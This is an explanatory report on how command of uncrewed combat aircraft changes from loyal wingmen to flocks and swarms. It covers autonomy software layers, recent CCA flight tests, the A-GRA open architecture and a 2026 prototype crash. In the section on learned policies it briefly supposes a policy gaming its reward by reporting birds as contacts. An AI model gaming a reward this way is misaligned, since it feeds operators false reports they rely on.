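# Loyal Wingmen, Flocks and Swarms: How Command Changes as Uncrewed Aircraft Formations Grow

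## The three stages and the terms they need

An uncrewed aircraft has no person on board. It may be flown by a crew elsewhere or by its own software. The US Air Force dates its modern use of such aircraft to 1995, when one squadron began flying the Predator. For most of the time since, each aircraft in the air has needed its own crew on the ground. Armed forces now want one person to direct several aircraft instead, or several hundred.

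The smallest formations use loyal wingmen. In a fighter formation, the wingman is the pilot who flies beside the leader to support and protect him. A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that does this work for a crewed aircraft and takes specific orders from it. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme aims to buy jet-powered aircraft of this kind. The largest formations are swarms, which have so many members (above a hundred, as a rule of thumb) that nobody can follow them individually, so the commander has to direct the swarm as a whole.

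*Loyal Wingman, Flocking, and Swarming* (Wassmuth and Blair, 2018) described a path between the two. Wassmuth and Blair were both Air Force lieutenant colonels and senior pilots, writing in a personal capacity for the website War on the Rocks. Their short, speculative essay reports no original experiments, but it ties each stage to a particular kind of order, so it can be checked against later programmes.

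### What the 2016 flight plan supplied

The first and last stages, loyal wingmen and swarms, come from the U.S. Air Force's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (SUAS) Flight Plan* (2016). Released in May 2016, it sets out a twenty-year vision for aircraft under 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) and covers three ways of using them with other aircraft. In swarming, networked aircraft work together towards a common objective. In teaming, the crew of another aircraft directs the small aircraft or its sensors and can hand control to someone else, such as a controller with the ground troops. A loyal wingman supports the aircraft that leads it by acting as a remote sensor, an extra weapon or a decoy.

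The Air Force presented these as parallel concepts and hinted at a sequence only in the plan's conclusion. There it placed more aircraft per person, partly through loyal wingmen, after the end of the then-current five-year budget plan, and operational swarming beyond the next decade. Seligman (2016), in *How Swarming Drones Could Change the Face of Air Warfare*, reported from the launch that Colonel Brandon Baker, chief of the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft capabilities division, would love to see working swarms by 2036 but could not project a timeline.

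Wassmuth and Blair also credit the flight plan with a much grander picture, in which one person controls thousands of aircraft "at the wave of a hand", as in the science fiction novel *Ender's Game*. But those words come from a speech Baker gave at an industry conference on 26 October 2016, five months after the plan came out. Defense News' *Air Force Seeking Out Ender's Game Technology to Enable Drone Swarms* (2016) reports the speech. In it, Baker also gave a more sober staffing estimate of a mission commander for each swarm and perhaps a second person to look after the network, the aircraft and their sensors.

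The swarm in the U.S. Air Force's flight plan can consist of as few as two aircraft, the operator can monitor each of them, and the network allows individual assignments. It would not count as a swarm under the test that Wassmuth and Blair later proposed. The plan's wingmen are small craft such as the Switchblade, a miniature flying munition, whereas Wassmuth and Blair write of full-sized aircraft, for instance an F-35 fighter leading one or several automated F-16s. The two officers kept the names "loyal wingman" and "swarm" for the first and last stages but changed much of what those names covered, and they added the flock as the middle stage.

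### From remote piloting to the swarm

Wassmuth and Blair start from a stage zero, remote piloting, which needs an aircraft, an autopilot and a data link. An autopilot is equipment that automatically holds an aircraft on a commanded course, height and speed. A data link is the radio connection that carries commands to the aircraft and brings back its position, condition and sensor data. The Predator and its successor, the Reaper, have all three but no further on-board decision-making, so they regard the Reaper as an ordinary attack aircraft whose crew sits elsewhere.

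Onboard computing power makes this path possible. Once an aircraft can carry out a simple task by itself, such as bombing a fixed target or firing a radar-guided missile at an enemy, it no longer needs a dedicated crew, and another pilot can take it along as a wingman. The U.S. Air Force had made a related distinction between automated and autonomous aircraft in the flight plan. An aircraft under remote control counts as automated, and most uncrewed aircraft in 2016 remained only automated even during lost link, when they had lost contact with whoever commanded them.

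The table sets out the scheme. The command aircraft is the one from which a person directs the formation.

| Stage | Uncrewed aircraft | Kind of order | What the commander can still see | Which aircraft do most of the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | One per crew | Direction of the flight itself | The one aircraft | The remotely piloted aircraft |
| Loyal wingman | One or a few | Specific actions | Each aircraft | The command aircraft; the wingman fills gaps |
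| Flock | About six to two dozen | General orders, plus tasks for single members | Each aircraft, as a distinct member | Both, about equally |
| Swarm | More than a hundred | Settings for the whole, such as density or direction of attack | Only the formation as a whole | The swarm |

Wassmuth and Blair illustrate the flock with a story about an assault helicopter that releases a dozen small drones as it crosses into enemy territory. The pilot calls for a formation, and the drones fan out ahead of her. They follow a restrictive firing rule and a list of threat priorities that the crew loaded after the previous day's planning. One drone finds an anti-aircraft gun and requests permission to engage. The pilot grants it, and the drone shoots the gun's crew with a built-in pistol. Another finds an armoured vehicle, which a pistol cannot destroy, and sends back its position. The pilot approves again,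 the helicopter fires an anti-tank missile, and the drone guides the missile over the last stretch. One general order covers movement and search, but the pilot still deals with individual drones when they find targets, and the heavy weapon stays on the helicopter.

In 2018 the two officers judged that nearly all the parts for this existed or soon would. They named CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, as an early candidate for flocking. They considered the swarm less mature, and imagined it flying alongside a command aircraft, riding inside one until close to the target, or defending a fixed place from the ground. Flying alongside is the hardest, because small propeller-driven aircraft are slow and a hundred fast engines are expensive.

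Wassmuth and Blair offer the numbers in the table as typical sizes and rules of thumb. A formation of fifty falls between a flock and a swarm and has no name, and one of four or five doesn't clearly fit as either a few wingmen or a flock. They distinguish a flock from a swarm mainly by whether the commander can still pick out individual aircraft. That presumably depends on the display, the speed of events and the commander's other tasks, as well as on the count. Fifty slow aircraft searching a forest might be easier to keep apart than fifteen fast ones in a dogfight.

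Commanding a loyal wingman differs from commanding a flock in the content of the orders. The pilot orders a wingman to take a specific action but gives a flock an aim. Wassmuth and Blair say that with a flock the command aircraft gives up direct control over the inputs of the other aircraft. This does not distinguish a flock from a loyal wingman, because they also place orders to a wingman above the level of control inputs.

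### Command, control and mission-type orders

That difference rests on military terms that predate uncrewed aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) gives the US joint doctrine definition of command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Control is authority, which may be less than full command, over part of what subordinates or other organisations do. "Command and control" means the exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission.

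Aviators use "control" more loosely. They say that a radar aircraft controls the fighters it directs. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) distinguishes this usage from the doctrinal one; the doctrinal term for the activity is battle management. Engineers use "control" in a third sense, for what an autopilot does to the rudder. Wassmuth and Blair's "close control of specific actions" uses the aviator's sense. For uncrewed formations, the practical division is between control in the aviator's sense, which is directing what an aircraft does from moment to moment, and command, which includes setting its aim and limits and answering for the result.

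A mission-type order states the aim and the limits and leaves the method to whoever carries it out. In its mission command doctrine, the U.S. Air Force gives the example of a wing that flew from Turkey in the 1991 Gulf War. Its commander, Brigadier General Lee Downer, received three broad tasks: attack Iraq's northern air bases, tie down ground forces near the Turkish border, and strike nuclear, biological and chemical facilities in the north. He decided how to carry them out, and the wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. The same publication gives the bombing of North Vietnam in Operation Linebacker II as an example of the opposite. A headquarters in Nebraska prescribed the bombers' direction, altitude and exit routes, and even the bank angle for the turn after weapons release. Crews knew these directives were contributing to losses, but the headquarters would not take their advice.

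A loyal wingman gets orders closer to the Nebraska kind, though in real time and from someone nearby. A flock is supposed to get mission-type orders like Downer's, but the term was borrowed from human command and fits software less well. Air Force doctrine bases mission-type orders on trust that people earn through shared experience, and on subordinates who depart from an order when it no longer fits the situation. Downer understood why he was attacking airfields. Software that receives an aim and some limits has to supply the method, and it also has to do something sensible when the aim stops making sense, which is much harder. Wassmuth and Blair say little about this; they ask that the pilot understand the flock's algorithms and know how to issue mission-type orders to it.

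Their account of the swarm also blurs the distinction between mission-type orders and aggregate command. They say that a carrier, their model for the swarm's command aircraft, has enough aircraft to require mission-type orders, but the orders they describe for the swarm itself are aggregate commands, which set a property of the whole formation, such as its density, area or direction of attack. An order to keep one aircraft over every square kilometre of a valley is aggregate, but it is also rigidly specific and gives no purpose. A "more abstract" order can therefore be one that leaves out the method or one that leaves out the individual aircraft. The flock requires the first kind of abstraction, and the swarm requires both.

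Two more phrases describe the person's role. A human in the loop must approve each action of a given kind, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. *Keeping the Human Involved*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Baker used these phrases when the flight plan came out to describe the move from a pilot who flies one aircraft to a pilot in charge of a largely autonomous fleet. He added that a human would still decide on air strikes. Either phrase means little unless the action is specified, because the same person can be on the loop for flying and in the loop for weapons, as the helicopter pilot in the story is.

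### A flock need not use flocking rules

"Flocking" has two meanings that are often confused. Wassmuth and Blair use the word mainly for their middle stage of command. In computer science and robotics, flocking rules are algorithms by which each aircraft steers by its neighbours, so that a formation holds together without a central plan. Wassmuth and Blair also write of "flocking formation algorithms" that the pilot has to understand.

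Whether a formation uses flocking rules is independent of whether it is a flock in the command sense. Three loyal wingmen could keep station by flocking rules, and so could a swarm of a thousand. A flock in the command sense could do without the rules if a computer on the command aircraft assigned every member its position. A demonstration of flocking rules with two dozen aircraft therefore does not show whether a pilot can give those aircraft an aim and let them work out how to achieve it.

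### The carrier analogy and coexistence

Wassmuth and Blair support their sequence with the history of US naval aviation under Admiral William Moffett in the 1920s and 1930s. Early naval aircraft scouted and spotted for the guns of the ship that launched them, as a loyal wingman assists its leader. The flock corresponds to an "aviation cruiser" with its own heavy weapons and fighters to scout for and defend it. The swarm corresponds to the fleet carrier, which Moffett pulled back from the line of battle and which fights entirely through its aircraft. As air wings grew, the ship had to give up control and issue more general commands.

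The analogy works well for where the fighting takes place. It is weaker on orders, because every aircraft that left a carrier had a pilot who could interpret a general command. Naval commanders controlled their forces less closely as numbers grew, but that does not show that software will use the added freedom well.

Wassmuth and Blair also use Moffett's navy to argue that the stages will coexist. Flying boats led to today's maritime patrol aircraft, and escort floatplanes led to the helicopters on destroyers. The big carriers displaced neither. Engineering trade-offs also support coexistence. Small aircraft are cheap to lose but cannot keep up with a jet. Larger ones can, and may carry data links that resist jamming better, but each loss takes away much of the formation's striking power. Wassmuth and Blair picture a future bomber surrounded by a defensive flock and carrying small swarms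 in its bomb bay instead of cluster munitions.

Stages that rely on different aircraft can coexist and need not wait for one another, so the scheme is less reliable as a forecast of the order in which they will arrive. The 2018 essay hints at this when it describes the flock as not yet within reach but notes that small Perdix drones could already leave a fighter's flare dispenser and form basic swarms. It presents the flock as a bridge largely because aviators would learn to lead aircraft they can still tell apart before they try to lead through algorithms alone.

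In this scheme, as the formation grows, orders become more abstract and the uncrewed aircraft take over more of the fighting from the command aircraft. Both trends can be tested. Wassmuth and Blair present them as moving together, but one could occur without the other. A single wingman that carries most of the missiles might do most of the shooting under very specific orders, while a large swarm of decoys under aggregate command might never fire.

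## How an uncrewed wingman turns an order into flight

Even a single wingman under specific orders needs a good deal of software to carry them out. The US Air Force divides that software into two layers. Mission autonomy turns a tactical order into manoeuvres, sensor use and proposed weapon use, and flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely along a commanded path.

Two officers explained the division on a panel transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of buying fighters and advanced aircraft for the Air Force, said the lower layer contains whatever is closely tied to flight-critical and safety-critical software. The upper layer contains what a pilot normally contributes in combat. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose Experimental Operations Unit works out how to use CCAs,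 called the upper layer "essentially the pilot in the seat".

### One order, layer by layer

Suppose the pilot of a crewed fighter wants an uncrewed wingman to patrol a box of airspace and report contacts, meaning other aircraft that its sensors detect. In recent Air Force demonstrations, the pilot taps the command into a tablet, and a data link carries it to the wingman's mission autonomy. The table shows how the order passes down through the system and how the report comes back up. It is simplified, and real designs will divide the work differently in places.

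| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet and data link | The pilot's choice of task and area | A structured message |
| Mission autonomy | The message, the mission plan, sensor contacts, position and fuel | A path with speeds and heights, plus sensor settings |
| Flight autonomy | The path, and measurements of speed, attitude, height and loading | Engine and control-surface settings |
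| Safety limits | The motion that those settings would produce | The same command, a milder one or a refusal |
| Report | Sensor contacts and the state of the task | A message on the pilot's display |

The message has to be more exact than the spoken order. It must include the corners of the box, the permitted heights, a finishing time and a rule for using the radar, because transmitting gives away the aircraft's position. The pilot has no time to enter all this in flight, so most of it has to come from the plan loaded beforehand. Jensen said "we fail" if a CCA reaches the meeting point without a set of requirements and constraints.

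Mission autonomy then checks whether the fuel will last and picks a flight pattern. A common one is the racetrack, two straight legs joined by half circles, with the straight legs positioned so that the radar faces the likely threat. Mission autonomy then produces a series of points to fly through and a schedule for the sensors. Flight autonomy controls the rudder. Many times a second, it compares the planned path with the aircraft's actual position and corrects for wind.

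The aircraft cannot fly some turns that look fine on a map. In a level turn at speed *V* and bank angle *φ*, the radius is *r* = *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and the wings must carry 1/cos *φ* times the aircraft's weight. At 200 metres a second (720 kilometres an hour), a half circle with a radius of 2 kilometres needs about 64 degrees of bank and a load of 2.3 times the weight. Suppose that the aircraft, with its present fuel and weapons, may carry only twice its weight. The lower layer then has to widen the turn to a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, slow down to about 184 metres a second, or refuse the turn. It must report the result to mission autonomy, which would otherwise plan the rest of the patrol as if the aircraft had flown the original turn.

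Mission autonomy shares responsibility for safety with the lower layer, because an aircraft can be aerodynamically sound and still fly into a block of altitudes assigned to another aircraft. Jensen's unit first wants mission autonomy to keep the aircraft within its airspace and away from other aircraft. In his example of a strike package of 150 aircraft, all the crews have to trust that the uncrewed aircraft will stay in their assigned block.

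When the radar detects an object, mission autonomy sends the pilot the object's position and course, and perhaps a guess at its type. The pilot also needs the kind of feedback Jensen described, which lets the pilot compare what the aircraft is doing with what the pilot commanded. Acknowledging the order is not enough, because the aircraft may receive it correctly but have too little fuel to carry it out.

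### Scripts, optimisation and learning

There are broadly three ways to build the part of mission autonomy that picks the next move. Suppose two contacts appear at opposite ends of the box.

A scripted behaviour follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as investigating the nearer contact first, breaking off when fuel falls below a set figure, and going home if the link fails. Anyone can read the rules and test each branch. Problems arise in situations that no branch covers, or when individually sensible rules conflict.

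Optimisation replaces the list of rules with a quantity to minimise. For the patrol it might be

*J* = *w*₁ × (area left unsearched) + *w*₂ × (exposure to enemy radar) + *w*₃ × (fuel burned),

subject to limits on turning, height and fuel reserve. The software searches for the path with the lowest *J*, flies the first part of it and then solves the problem again with fresh data. It can cope with arrangements of contacts that no engineer foresaw. But its answer is only as good as its model of the enemy's radar, and someone has to choose the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, which amounts to deciding in advance how much risk to the aircraft a square kilometre of search is worth.

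A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the current situation directly to an action. Engineers train it on a very large number of simulated missions, adjusting it to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ *γᵗrₜ*], where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. The finished policy responds quickly and may use tactics that nobody wrote down. It can also exploit flaws in the reward. For example, if training rewards every reported contact, the policy may learn to report birds as contacts. The policy also learns from a simulator that will differ from the real world in important ways.

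One aircraft can use all three. A learned policy might choose which contact to approach, an optimiser might draw the path, and a script might enforce the fuel reserve. This mixture is probably the sensible choice, because it uses readable rules where a mistake would mean losing an aircraft.

The choice also affects the debrief. Fighter pilots repeatedly ask each other why they did something until they find the error in perception, decision or execution. Jensen found that with mission autonomy, this meant software engineers searching through code. He would like to ask a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) why the aircraft did what it did at a given moment. Such a model could summarise a script's log of which rule fired, but a learned policy may leave no such record of its reasons, and a fluent explanation could be wrong without anyone noticing. Helfrich's team is trying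 to find out what commands and logic it can extract from the software.

The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, lists large language models among the factors that make CCAs highly capable wingmen. The officers on the panel described a use for these models only in the debrief.

### What the flights have tested

The idea of a portable software pilot is older than the current aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* traces it to Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory project that was running by 2018 and already kept its software independent of the airframe. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, also credits the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, with letting people supervise autonomy in flight and learn how far to trust it.

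Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works has used AI pilots to fight as well as fly with two L-29 jets, an old trainer type. Calibre Defence's *Skunk Works shows airborne battle management of AI pilots* reports that the AI pilots worked together on an offensive mission to defeat simulated enemy aircraft.

That arrangement is a reasonable way to test how the software copes with wind, engine lag and the other jet's actual position, because the jets were real and a desktop simulation gets none of these quite right. But a simulated enemy reaches the software as data, with no faint radar returns, jamming, decoys or airliners that briefly resemble bombers unless the testers add them. The enemy also fights only in the ways that somebody programmed.

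A crewed opponent would be less predictable, but the test would then need rules to protect the pilot, such as a minimum distance between aircraft and a minimum altitude. Software can become very good at fighting under those rules, but in combat the hard part may be finding and identifying the enemy before the fight starts. Combat may also involve a dozen aircraft and long-range missiles, while the test had only two aircraft fighting with guns.

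Scores can also mislead when they come from only a few fights. A program with a 55 per cent chance of winning each dogfight would still win five out of five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). At the usual level of confidence, five straight wins therefore show little more than that the program is more likely to win than lose against the same opponent under the same rules.

The CCA flights of 2026 were more modest and therefore easier to interpret. In February, RTX Collins Aerospace's mission autonomy software, Sidekick, flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A. A person on the ground sent commands directly to the aircraft, which carried them out for more than four hours, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a page on the government portal for these standards. Later that month, Shield AI's Hivemind flew the other prototype, Anduril's YFQ-44A. Helfrich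 said that both programs behaved in the air as they had in simulation, though the teams were still learning how to allow for wind and wind shear. Jensen compared the tasks to those of a student pilot, so the flights are useful evidence that the simulators are good for routine tasks.

The flight closest to the patrol order was by Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ, a Model 437 testbed aircraft. Under Hivemind it flew a combat air patrol and target engagement manoeuvres, then switched back to Northrop's own software, Prism. According to Open Arsenal, the flight showed that the aircraft could host another firm's software, which does not establish that it patrols well.

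"Fully autonomous" can mean even less than that. Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, relays a company release about a newer aircraft, the YFQ-48A Talon Blue, which taxied, took off, manoeuvred and landed. These are largely lower-layer tasks, and the release leaves open how much tactical judgement the software exercised between take-off and landing.

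Weapons tests soon followed. Anduril carried out its first live-fire test in July 2026. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that General Atomics' aircraft had since become the first CCA to launch an air-to-air weapon from an internal bay. It fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Because the target was digital, the test provides much more evidence about whether the aircraft can release a missile safely than about whether it can win a fight.

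### One aircraft, several software pilots

Northrop's aircraft could host Shield AI's program because both follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard the Air Force owns and uses to buy software separately from aircraft. Colonel John Dayton called this policy "mission autonomy sold separately" (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*).

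Slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) show how the work is divided. The aircraft maker supplies the flight autonomy and builds a vehicle that complies with A-GRA. A mission autonomy firm writes software that also complies with A-GRA, and the aircraft maker integrates it into the vehicle. A-GRA specifies the connection between the vehicle and the software. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* adds that a consortium including the Air Force developed standard interfaces, reference code and a development kit that firms can use to write their own behaviours.

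In the patrol example, if every firm sends "fly to this point at this speed and height" in the same format, and every aircraft returns its position and fuel in the same format, a firm doesn't have to rewrite its patrol software for each airframe. The Air Force also avoids what it calls vendor lock, in which only the original supplier can change a system and sets the price accordingly. Because the flight-critical code doesn't change, the Air Force can update tactics without reassessing whether the aircraft is fit to fly.

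On 24 February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Hivemind became active and carried out a set of test tasks. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own mission software, Lattice, which completed the same tasks before the aircraft landed.

Open Arsenal describes swapping the software between platforms in hours, while Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integrating Hivemind with a new platform takes weeks. Both could be true if the shorter time applies only to aircraft on which engineers have already done the integration. The February switch was faster still, but both programs were presumably aboard before take-off.

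The evidence that either program can fly both prototypes is also weaker than the slogans imply. In the flights that Air & Space Forces Magazine describes, Sidekick flew only the YFQ-42A prototype and Hivemind only the YFQ-44A. The magazine writes that both programs have flown aircraft from both makers, but the General Atomics aircraft that Hivemind flew was the older MQ-20 Avenger, on which the YFQ-42A was based. Bradley said that the Air Force requires his firm's software to fly both prototypes in simulation, but paired it with one for flight tests because time was short.

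Programs that share a common interface can still differ in quality. Jensen said that the mission autonomy systems and the aircraft differ in what they can do, and that his unit will have to learn the strengths of each. He hopes one day to send a complaint to the firm after a flight and load the corrected version the next morning. The architecture makes that practical, but testing must still establish whether the correction has broken something else, which is hard to do overnight with learned software.

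In July 2026 the Air Force published A-GRA and a second standard, which covers sensors and other mission equipment. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) notes that both standards separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems, and that the Air Force hopes to attract firms beyond its usual contractors.

### The awards of June 2026

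By then the Air Force had already bought on this basis. In June, four months ahead of schedule, it announced separate awards for aircraft and software in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The makers of both prototypes, General Atomics and Anduril, received contracts to finish developing and then produce the FQ-42A and FQ-44A for Increment 1, the programme's first batch. (The Y in the earlier names marks a prototype.) Military Times reported that the Air Force would not disclose the value of the contracts or how many aircraft each firm will build.

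Six firms entered a six-year pool for the software awards: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, received money to start work immediately in the first of two six-month rounds. Helfrich explained the rounds in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. After the first, the Air Force will keep two firms, or perhaps one. By the end of the second, the remaining firm must meet the standard for initial operating capability, the point at which the Air Force judges a system ready for first use. The Air Force is due to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

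Anduril's place among the three shows that separating software from aircraft has had some effect. In February the Air Force was not considering Lattice for Increment 1. Anduril appears to have paid for Lattice's development itself, and Lattice was flying before the awards on an aircraft that could accept it. Anduril also makes that aircraft, so an outsider would face a harder task.

The payment terms are also unusual, because the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a firm delivers a combat capability that meets operators' needs and reflects their feedback. It can order licences from any of the six firms during the six years, so a firm that loses in 2027 could still get orders later. But the primary supplier will have the most flying hours and pilot feedback, and rivals may struggle to catch up, whatever the interface allows.

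The Air Force committed to producing the aircraft about a year before it expects to choose their main mission autonomy software, which matters when judging how mature the loyal wingman is. Helfrich defends this sequence, saying he bristles when people ask whether mission autonomy will be ready on day one, because the first version is meant to be a minimum that improves with use. That plan is defensible for mission autonomy, at least for simple tasks, but flight autonomy has to work on the first take-off.

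### The crash of 6 April 2026

On that day, at about 1 p.m. Pacific time, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was lost. Defense Daily's *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap* reported that General Atomics described it as one of several aircraft built to represent the production version, and that the company paused flight tests.

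Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that the company found a problem with an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it would balance. The company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot developed for the CCA prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

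The statement that Ryan reports doesn't explain how the miscalculation led to the crash, but the physics suggests why such an error is dangerous. An aircraft's minimum flying speed rises with the square root of its weight, so an aircraft 10 per cent heavier than the figure its autopilot uses will stall at a speed about 5 per cent higher than the autopilot calculates. An error in the centre of gravity creates an unexpected turning force that tips the nose up or down. In steady flight, this force is roughly the aircraft's weight multiplied by the distance of the error. For an imaginary 3,000-kilogram aircraft whose centre of gravity is 10 centimetres from the position its software uses, it comes to about 2,900 newton-metres, the effect of hanging some 300 kilograms from the end of a one-metre lever.

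An autopilot can usually correct for small errors of this kind, because it measures the nose's movement and counters it. But it may also use the aircraft's weight and balance to decide how strongly to correct. If those figures are wrong, its corrections can be too weak, or so strong that the aircraft swings past the intended attitude and back again. Just after take-off, air flows slowly over the control surfaces, which makes them less effective, and the aircraft has little height in which to recover. An error in the weight and balance figures can therefore destroy a jet. Whether any of this happened on 6 April is for the investigators to determine.

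By the company's account, the lower layer failed, so neither better tactics nor another firm's mission software would have made a difference. Every program in the pool relies on the aircraft to climb when it requests a climb at a certain speed. The YFQ-42A's autopilot was new and not settled, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the software competition, which does not mention the crash, treats the aircraft's flight software as already settled, so that firms can update the upper layer freely. A-GRA keeps changes in mission software from disturbing flight software, but it cannot fix errors in the flight software itself.

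General Atomics changed the software, went through safety reviews and resumed flying. The production contract came less than three months after the crash. That was quick, but finding and correcting the faulty calculation gave more reason for confidence than an unexplained loss would have, and the Air Force was buying a second type of aircraft from another maker anyway.

The second type is worth having for this reason alone. Copies of one aircraft normally carry the same flight software, so they all share any wrong formula in it. Human wingmen rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. A pilot leading four identical uncrewed wingmen could lose them all to a single error if the conditions that trigger it arise for all four at once, for instance when they take off with the same unusual load.

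The problem continues in flight. The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel throughout the patrol. When a missile leaves the bay, as one did in the test reported in December, the aircraft's weight drops suddenly and its balance shifts. The autopilot has to get the new weight and balance right while still flying the manoeuvre that mission autonomy commanded.

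## How one pilot directs several wingmen

The pilot who sends the patrol order also has to fly a fighter and perhaps fight an enemy. Directing wingmen takes time away from that work, so the number a pilot can lead depends on how long each one needs the pilot's attention and how long it can then operate alone.

### Steering, waypoints, plays and goals

Steering is the most direct order. The person moves a stick or sets a heading, and the uncrewed aircraft follows. This needs little software but occupies the person almost continuously. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) cites reports that uncrewed aircraft over Afghanistan needed four or five controllers each, all fully engaged in low-level control, often by joystick. Miller and his colleagues considered continuous joystick control of several aircraft beyond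 any operator's capacity. A fighter pilot could hardly attempt it while using both hands to fly their own aircraft.

Waypoints are points on a map that the aircraft flies through in order. The pilot can look away between points, which is a large improvement over steering. But waypoints don't include the purpose of the flight, so if an enemy radar appears beside the route, an aircraft that has only waypoints to follow will stay on course until the pilot notices the radar and moves them. With four aircraft and five waypoints each, the pilot also has to enter twenty points, and the routes must not cross at the same height and time.

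A play is a procedure that the pilot and the software both know in advance, so the pilot can start it by name. Miller and colleagues took the idea from team sports. A quarterback, though fully occupied himself, directs the other players by calling a play that gives each of them a goal and an acceptable range of behaviour. The work was part of a DARPA programme whose goal was for one person to control five or more uncrewed combat aircraft in a realistic simulation. Miller and Parasuraman later developed the idea in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, where they argue that supervisor and subordinates need a shared model that arranges tasks in levels, so that the supervisor can delegate at whichever level suits the moment.

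In the 2002 version, the play "ground attack" consists of flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing the air defences with artillery, a decoy or an attack by another aircraft. Somebody has to give the software the target, but it may choose the route. A human pilot would understand the same from the words "ground attack" at a briefing.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes how a person uses such a playbook. The user picks "airfield denial" and then marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. These five selections can be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. Planning software fills in the remaining steps or reports that the task is impossible, for instance because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. A user who wants more control can go down a level and specify whether the aircraft fly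 in together or dispersed. However, the prototype was a ground-based tool for planning before the mission, and making five selections is much harder in a turning fighter than at a desk.

A goal also leaves out the procedure. According to Miller, a subordinate given a plan must follow it if possible, regardless of the outcome, while a subordinate given a goal must bring about the desired state by any available means or report that it cannot. "Fly an airfield attack" is a plan, and "keep that airfield closed until noon" is a goal. The prototype accepted plans but not yet goals.

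Miller adds three kinds of instruction that a pilot could combine with either. A prohibition rules something out, such as flying through a certain valley. A stipulation requires something, such as a particular rendezvous point. A policy assigns values to outcomes in advance, much as the weights do in an optimised patrol. A goal with a few prohibitions comes close to a mission-type order. The pilot can give it quickly but has to predict how the software will pursue it, and correcting a wrong prediction may take longer than entering waypoints would have.

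### The F-22 tests

Pilots have begun to give such orders in flight. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) reported that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries in an air combat training exercise in Florida. The Air Force release says the flight reduced pilot workload but gives no measurement. The F-15E carries a weapons officer in the back seat, who can take over some of the work.

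The F-22 is a stricter test because it has only one seat, and the Air Force has chosen it as the first fighter to work with CCAs. On 21 October 2025, over the Nevada Test and Training Range, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet standing in for a CCA. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works led the test, and L3Harris supplied a radio for each aircraft. The companies paid for the flight themselves, according to Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025). Lockheed Martin (2025) says the pilot commanded the MQ-20 to execute "a specific mission profile", which sounds more like calling a play than steering.

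An F-22 also worked with an MQ-20 at Edwards Air Force Base in California in the last quarter of 2025, according to Autonodyne (2026), a software firm that took part. The two types flew together there again on 13 February 2026. The pilot used the latest government reference autonomy software and Bashi, a cockpit interface that Autonodyne is developing under an Air Force contract. The orders included tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes and a combat air patrol, according to Autonodyne. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) also lists engaging an airborne threat. The pilot could therefore switch between waypoints and something like plays during one flight, as Miller had recommended.

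Accounts conflict on how the February test differed from the first. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reported that government software running on the F-22 had replaced the tablet. Autonodyne writes that the pilot used "the Bashi tablet", and it is the better authority because it makes the interface. Government software was also not wholly new, since Breaking Defense reports that the October flight already used a government reference architecture. The disagreement matters because, as SlashGear also notes, a General Atomics vice president has admitted how hard it is to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons, and the February test did not remove that difficulty.

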